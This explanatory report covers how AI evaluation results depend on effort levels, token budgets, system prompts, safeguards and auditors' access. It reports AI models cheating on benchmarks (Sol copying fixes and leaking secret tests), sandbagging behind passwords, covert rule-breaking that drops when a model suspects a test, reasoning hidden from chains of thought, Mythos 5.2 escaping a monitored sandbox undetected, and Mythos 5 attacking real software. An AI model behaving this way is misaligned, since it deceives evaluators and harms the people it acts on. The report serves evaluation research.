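On recent models, the highest effort setting usually scores best. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels. The model's score on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, where it wrote 11 times as many tokens. Claude Opus 5's results varied more on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. The news site The Decoder reported ratings of 1,223 at low effort, 1,470 at medium and 1,861 at max. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 638-point lead, the gap between low and max, wins about 98% of the time. At low effort, Opus 5 ranked slightly below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at its own maximum.

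Older models gained less reliably from higher reasoning effort. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They compared high reasoning effort with low or none in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. Their high setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not apply to current models, which can reason for much longer.

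A total score can also hide losses on individual tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at different effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort. At the next level up it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, for a total of 73. Each task ran only once per level, and when the researchers ran another benchmark four times, such losses were about as common as chance would produce. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the extra effort did any harm, because a single run per task can settle little.

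Higher effort settings also made Sol more likely to look up answers. SWE-Bench Pro tests agents on repairing real software, and its original test environment included each project's history, where an agent could find the correct repair. Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Someone who saw only the original scores might have attributed the gains at higher effort to better reasoning, when they came partly from copying.

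Raising reasoning effort has mixed effects on safety and conduct. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that more effort led models to refuse more harmful requests, though they still gave some unsafe answers. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall teamwork scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered that of a sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7. All six became worse at handling conflict. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 answered 18 dilemmas 40 times at each effort level. It reasoned about none of them at the two lowest levels and about a fifth at the highest, but its choices did not measurably change.

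The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *RT-Safe* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that move through an environment in real time, gives a collision count for a model called Sol of 36.8 at low effort (the default), 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the higher setting. Sol's developer could truthfully report that the higher setting reduced collisions compared with low effort, while a critic could truthfully report that it increased them compared with medium.

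### Token budget and repeated attempts

A token budget limits how much a model can read and write during a whole task, so a low budget can stop an agent before it finishes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from UK AISI, raised the budget for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task. The average gains beyond the budgets that testers typically use were very uneven:

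| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

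The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

In these experiments, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and on most of the benchmarks a task counted as solved if any of them was right. This rule resembles pass@k, and it overstates how useful a model is to people who can't tell which answer is correct. Repeated submission raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not.

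Token budgets matter most when a company wants to show that its model falls short of a dangerous capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's own hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The institute also measured task length by the time a skilled human needs, and estimated the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If a company's danger threshold were 8 hours, a model with these results would be below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

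The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A company that keeps its old budget to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. Testing at larger budgets is expensive, though. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by the same amount, so each further gain took more extra tokens than the last. AISI notes that it ran too few samples to estimate the exact success rates.

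### System prompt

A system prompt can raise a model's refusal rate by helping it recognise harmful requests, or by making it more inclined to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It starts from *H*, the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and *FA*, the share of safe requests it refuses by mistake. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve:

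d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher *d′* means the model is better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each written at three levels of clarity and in several wordings. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that urged the model to refuse and 0.553 with prompts that urged it to answer, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on *d′* were smaller and less consistent. The clearest difference was between prompts that encouraged direct answers (2.46) and prompts that told the model to rely on evidence (2.25).

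If a model had a *d′* of 2.4 under both kinds of prompt, the prompt that urges refusal would raise its refusal rate from 74% to 82% on unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% on safe ones. An evaluator who tried only unsafe requests would report that the model had become safer and miss the added refusals of safe requests.

The evidence is much stronger for open-weight models than for the leading commercial ones. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 different requests in the refusal analysis, compared with 850 for the open-weight models.

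### Tools, scaffolds and graders

A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may respond differently when it has tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still registered much of a request's harmfulness but applied a different threshold for refusing. Their refusals were also easier to disrupt. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. A refusal rate from chat tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model refuses in a product that can send email or run code.

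The scaffold affects what an agent can achieve. In the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 11 of 12 on a software-repair test. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct, so a tester could favour one company by choosing the scaffold.

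Scaffolds can also contain errors that invalidate a result. One that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included examples from the test in its instructions. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, when they searched the logs with an automated tool.

A score also depends on the instructions given to the grading model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of those instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses counted as harmful was 13.3% with one version and 37.5% with another. Across the models tested, most of the variation came from rewording instructions while keeping the same structure and framing. An outsider who wants to reproduce a company's safety figure may therefore need its grading instructions as much as its temperature setting.

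### Safeguards on and off

Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026 how much a filter can affect a published score. Anthropic's filters screened each prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. When a filter flagged a prompt, API customers received a refusal unless they had chosen to have it sent to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published scores both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its overall score across Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the drop on GPQA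 Diamond.

The higher GPQA figure includes answers from Opus 4.8, and the lower one counts questions that the filters blocked, so neither measures Fable 5 with its safeguards off. Measuring the same model without filters would have required access to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Separating Fable 5's answers from Opus 4.8's also took work, because Anthropic's Claude Code software recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer itself.

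The amount of fallback also varies by test and by model version. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place. With Fable 5.1 in September, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across Artificial Analysis's whole index. Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so a score with safeguards on may soon be out of date.

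Evaluators need results with the safeguards off to support claims about what the model can do, and results with them on to support claims about what customers can get from it. The difference between the two is what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards.

### A test plan and its statistics

Varying several settings together quickly becomes expensive. Three temperatures, three effort levels, two safeguard states and three system prompts make 54 configurations. Running 500 test items five times in each configuration would take 135,000 runs. At about $1.84 per agent run, the average in the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, this would cost almost $250,000, though simple questions would cost far less.

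Even this many runs may not detect a difference that matters. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in one configuration and 2% in another. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs needed in each is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm when the two rates are the same. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per configuration.

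The plan provides 2,500 runs per configuration, but the five runs of each item are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,500 runs are equivalent to about 830 independent ones, which is enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 3%, but not from 2%. Larsen's results suggest the correlation can be high, since at least three quarters of requests received the same label in all five runs even at temperature 1.

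An evaluator who can afford more runs should usually use them to test new items. Using the same items in every configuration also helps, because comparing each item's results across configurations removes some of the variation.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator runs 54 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^54, or 94%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 54, or about 0.0009. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate then takes more independent runs, about 5,100 per configuration.

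Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 54, the next smallest with 0.05 / 53, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. An evaluator who is only looking for differences to investigate further can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged results.

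Any configuration with a surprising result needs new runs before publication, because the result may be due to chance. If all 54 configurations had a true failure rate of 1%, and each had 2,500 independent runs, the worst would typically show a failure rate of about 1.5%.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by making fewer comparisons. To learn whether temperature matters overall, they can pool the 18 configurations at each temperature and compare the three groups in a single planned test. Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed their system prompts this way. Pooling can miss a failure that occurs only in a particular combination, such as high effort with the filters off, so evaluators need to specify in advance which combinations worry them.

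### What public interfaces let a tester change

Larsen could vary temperature and seed freely because the models were open-weight. Commercial models give customers fewer controls, and some cannot be tested in all 54 configurations. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top_p only when reasoning effort is set to "none", so a tester cannot vary temperature and the amount of reasoning together. GPT-5.4 has the same restriction, which also applies to log-probabilities.

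Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports setting the temperature. A user report from April 2026, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, describes an error message when trying to set it. OpenRouter instead ignores the setting, so a tester who doesn't notice could publish "temperature zero" results from runs at the default temperature. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so testers who used it to compare effort levels were comparing identical configurations.

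Customers can still choose effort levels, and companies have added new ones. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a "max" level introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Customers have less control over the exact amount of reasoning. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a request that sets a fixed reasoning budget for that model returns an error. Opus 4.7's reasoning text is also hidden by default, and customers have to request a summary to see any of it.

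API customers can still write their own system prompts and attach their own tools. But according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if a tester edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. Testers can avoid this by starting a new conversation with a different prompt, but some experiments need to change one detail halfway through a long task.

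A paying customer can test how results change with effort, total token budget, system prompts, tools and scaffolds, which include some of the settings that affect capability most. But Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent customers from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result. Customers need the company's help to vary temperature on many recent models, or to run any test with the filters off.

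Disclosure would solve much of the problem for settings that customers can still control. An outsider who knew the company's effort level, budget, prompts and grading instructions could rerun many of its tests without special access. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) likewise treats inference settings and scoring criteria as things evaluators must attend to for comparable results.

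### Whether unusual settings matter for ordinary use

Hardly anyone runs a model at a temperature of 1.5 or spends 50 million tokens on a task, so a company could reasonably object that failures under those conditions reveal little about everyday harm. The failure rate at an extreme setting doesn't estimate what ordinary users experience, and an average over 54 configurations doesn't either, because users aren't spread evenly across them. A strange system prompt may also make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested.

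The objection is much weaker when the concern is misuse, because attackers choose the settings that suit them and can keep trying. Larsen looked at the requests that a model had fully complied with at least once in its 20 runs. For half of them, an attacker would need about two tries or fewer, on average, to get a harmful answer. Well-funded attackers can already afford large token budgets, and AISI expects such budgets to become more accessible as the cost per token falls.

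Models also have no single ordinary configuration. Businesses write their own system prompts and connect their own tools. Default effort also differs between models. In RT-Safe, it was low for Sol and medium for the other seven. A company can change its default after testing, and results from a range of settings give some warning of how such a change might affect the model's behavior.

Customers can't change some settings. If a company fixes the temperature on its servers, only someone who holds the weights can run the model at a temperature of 1.5. A test at that setting is still relevant if the company plans to release the weights or fears their theft, but it matters little if customers can reach the model only through the company's own service. Evaluators can report the default configuration as the main result and state who could use each of the others.

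## What deeper access to the model reveals

An evaluator who controls every setting still sees only what the model writes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a serious audit needs more than this. Charnock and colleagues later drew on that paper's definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Several teams have since compared auditors with different kinds of access. Deeper access usually helped, but how much depended on what the auditor was looking for, and some methods that examine the model's internals raised false alarms.

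### The argument of 2024

Casper and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of them, so their tests reflect their guesses about where the problems are.

Ordinary testing can still measure common failures well. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. (For *n* independent tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*.) But this limit applies only to requests like those sampled, and the sample may never include a backdoor's trigger or an odd string of characters that works as a jailbreak.

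White-box access makes it more efficient to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to change a prompt, look at the reply and try again. With gradients, software can estimate which changes to the prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, and try those first. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. Researchers used gradients to find a prompt that worked on an open model, then found that the same prompt worked on the closed ones.

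Access to a model's internals can also give better evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Hundreds of test conversations may reveal pandering, but if they don't, the evaluator has learned only that the model didn't pander in those conversations. If a classifier that reads the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to their politics at all. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

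The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. If an auditor knows that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers during training, they have a good idea which biases to look for. Having the developer's code can also save an auditor weeks of work configuring fine-tuning.

In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. But they concede that some black-box attacks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, are competitive with attacks that use its internals. This is particularly true for language models, because text is harder than images to optimise with gradients.

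Cen and Alur (2024) are more positive about black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They consider it the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. It also works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They add that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true of a simple classifier, which gives the same answer whoever asks, but may not be true of a model that can recognise a test.

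### Tests that change the model itself

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, which is called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. This produced 65 models, including checkpoints from different stages of training.

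They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five of the attacks changed only the model's input. The other six tampered with the model, by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of the dangerous material, where guessing gives about 25%. These are the results for four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
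|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering with the model brought most of it back. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper attack resistance withstood the attacks best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent.

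These results matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, or which customers can fine-tune. For a closed model, their value depends on whether tampering can help predict the success of jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues checked this by comparing the attacks. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI also contributed a private input attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

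Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what clever prompting might achieve, but the estimate may be far too cautious. For representation rerouting it is 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. A developer could fairly object to a verdict based on a danger that no customer can bring about. All 65 models also came from one small model, so the pattern may differ for others.

### Auditing games

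In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known example in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) summarise it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the public interface did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

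Auditors did much worse in a harder game later that year. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describe it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. A red team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but could have odd habits that the red team had added to confuse the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

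The auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe multiplies each number in a list of activations *h* by a learned weight from a list *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

An auditor sets *w* and *b* using examples already known to be deceptive or honest, and then applies the probe to new activations.

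The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were sandbagging. The probes pointed to sandbagging in one of the two models that were doing it, but unusual behavior in the honest models also triggered them. The auditors found the probes hard to calibrate and check, so they didn't know how much to trust them.

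The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But it also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on a different test, or training the models not to refuse, didn't expose the sandbaggers. The auditors finished with two of the five right.

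Fine-tuning removed the sandbagging even when nobody could tell which models were doing it, which is encouraging for evaluators who only want to know how capable a model is. The result is less encouraging for those who want to know whether a model is deceiving its testers. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, but the auditors in this game raised many false alarms even with access to activations and training.

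The red team had built the sandbagging in directly, so the models never reasoned about it in writing and auditors could not detect it from their chain of thought. Sandbagging that came from a model's own reasoning might be easier to catch, or harder if the model adapted to the auditors' methods. The study also had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round in which reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked. Goyal and colleagues cite another comparison, of deception probes, in which white-box methods only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

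### Access, queries and computing power

Auditing games compare teams that each have a fixed package of resources. Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources separately: the auditor's depth of access to the model, number of queries, and computing power. They looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, one resource can replace the other.

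The auditor in each experiment was a small neural network, trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. The network's size represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the audited model's final answer. The next level added the scores behind that answer, and later levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random seeds.

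In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics *x*, and *A* is the person's group. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10.

Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by secretly running the model on a different input from the one the auditor sent and reporting that result. To make the false answer plausible, the researchers chose the input most similar to the auditor's that the model would put in the opposite category with about the same confidence.

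In the last task, the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. The models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

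The researchers measured success on the last two tasks by AUROC, the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect auditor scores 1.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B), Gemma 3 (27B), Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen 2.5 (72B) |
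| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Weights in the auditor's network | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of deeper access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13 on average; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |
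| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small auditors | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger auditor | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest sizes | At most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

Queries and computing power could largely replace deeper access for measuring the fairness gap. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor's main difficulty is collecting enough outputs.

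For substituted answers, an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Seeing the score behind the prediction helped, and so did seeing the hidden layer nearest the input, which probably preserves information about the true input that later layers have lost.

Lie detection fell in between. With 3,000 examples but no hidden layers, the auditor reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 examples and one hidden layer, it reached 0.92, so adding a single layer helped more than increasing the data thirtyfold. With both 3,000 examples and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. For Mistral, however, enough data could make up for the missing layers.

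The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included a model denying that it knew something when the user had stated a harmful purpose, and a model choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On the second kind, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 with the most data, which is no better than guessing. Extra access and extra data sometimes lowered the scores, perhaps because the detectors had learned the details of one type of lie, or traces of the instruction to deceive, instead of something common to all lies.

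### Whether these experiments apply to commercial models

Each of the small classifiers takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 weights, so some of the auditors' networks were over 200 times larger than the models they audited. Nobody will audit a leading commercial model with a network that much larger than the model. The general pattern may still hold, because it follows from the tasks. A property defined by a model's outputs can be measured from its outputs, whatever the model's size, and an auditor can't tell from a plausible yes-or-no answer which input produced it. However, the number of queries needed to match a given level of access should not be expected to carry over.

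The four language models are closer to commercial ones, but the results varied between them. An auditor who read only the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma. A rule about access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another. The auditor also needs replies already labelled as lies, which are hard to obtain for a new model that may be deceiving people in unknown ways.

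Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to weights, fine-tuning or training data, which the more successful auditors had in the other experiments. Their results suggest that regulators should decide what an audit is for before deciding how much access it needs. The lie-detection results also suggest a compromise. If most of the benefit on commercial models also came from the layer nearest the output, a company could expose that layer and keep the rest private.

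### Evaluation awareness

Deeper access becomes more valuable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the most detailed argument on this point. It calls evaluation awareness "verbalised" if the model mentions the test in its chain of thought and "unverbalised" if it doesn't. Unverbalised awareness may show up only in the model's activations.

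To test whether this awareness changes behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and counted its covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning while it works.

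With access to activations, evaluators can try to suppress the awareness itself. They compare the model's activations on prompts that look like tests with its activations on prompts that look like real use, and so find a direction *v* associated with recognising a test. Then they adjust the activations *h* as the model answers:

h′ = h − αv

The number α controls the strength of the adjustment. This technique is called steering. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes it among many others, and compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. Anthropic used steering on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

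Activations can also reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. Apollo reports that Anthropic found verbalised awareness in 0.8% of cases with Mythos Preview and unverbalised awareness in 6.5%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading activations indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test, and that this had influenced a real choice, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's reassuring results.

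Outside testers have found similar awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

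Chains of thought are also becoming a less complete record of what a model is doing. In the same research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that these problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when UK AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. If a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, evaluators have more reason to want access to its activations.

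UK AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The version of Mythos 5.2 it tested had its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

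Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It wants them to have raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and any steering tools the company uses in its own tests. Apollo earns its income from this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the outcome, and the evidence for "always" is thin. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

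peralice calls the results very tentative, since they took only a couple of days to produce. They do show that an outsider who controls nothing but the prompt can sometimes detect that a model behaves differently in tests. What this method can't do is find a test-aware model that has already seen through the unmarked version of the task, because it would behave well in both.

Raw reasoning can also mislead the people who read it. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who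 believed the reasoning would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can get much more access than the public and still fail to measure a model's capabilities. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version of the model, raw chains of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and answers to questions about risk. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

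Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests its program had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
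|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

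METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its judgement depended partly on the company's own results.

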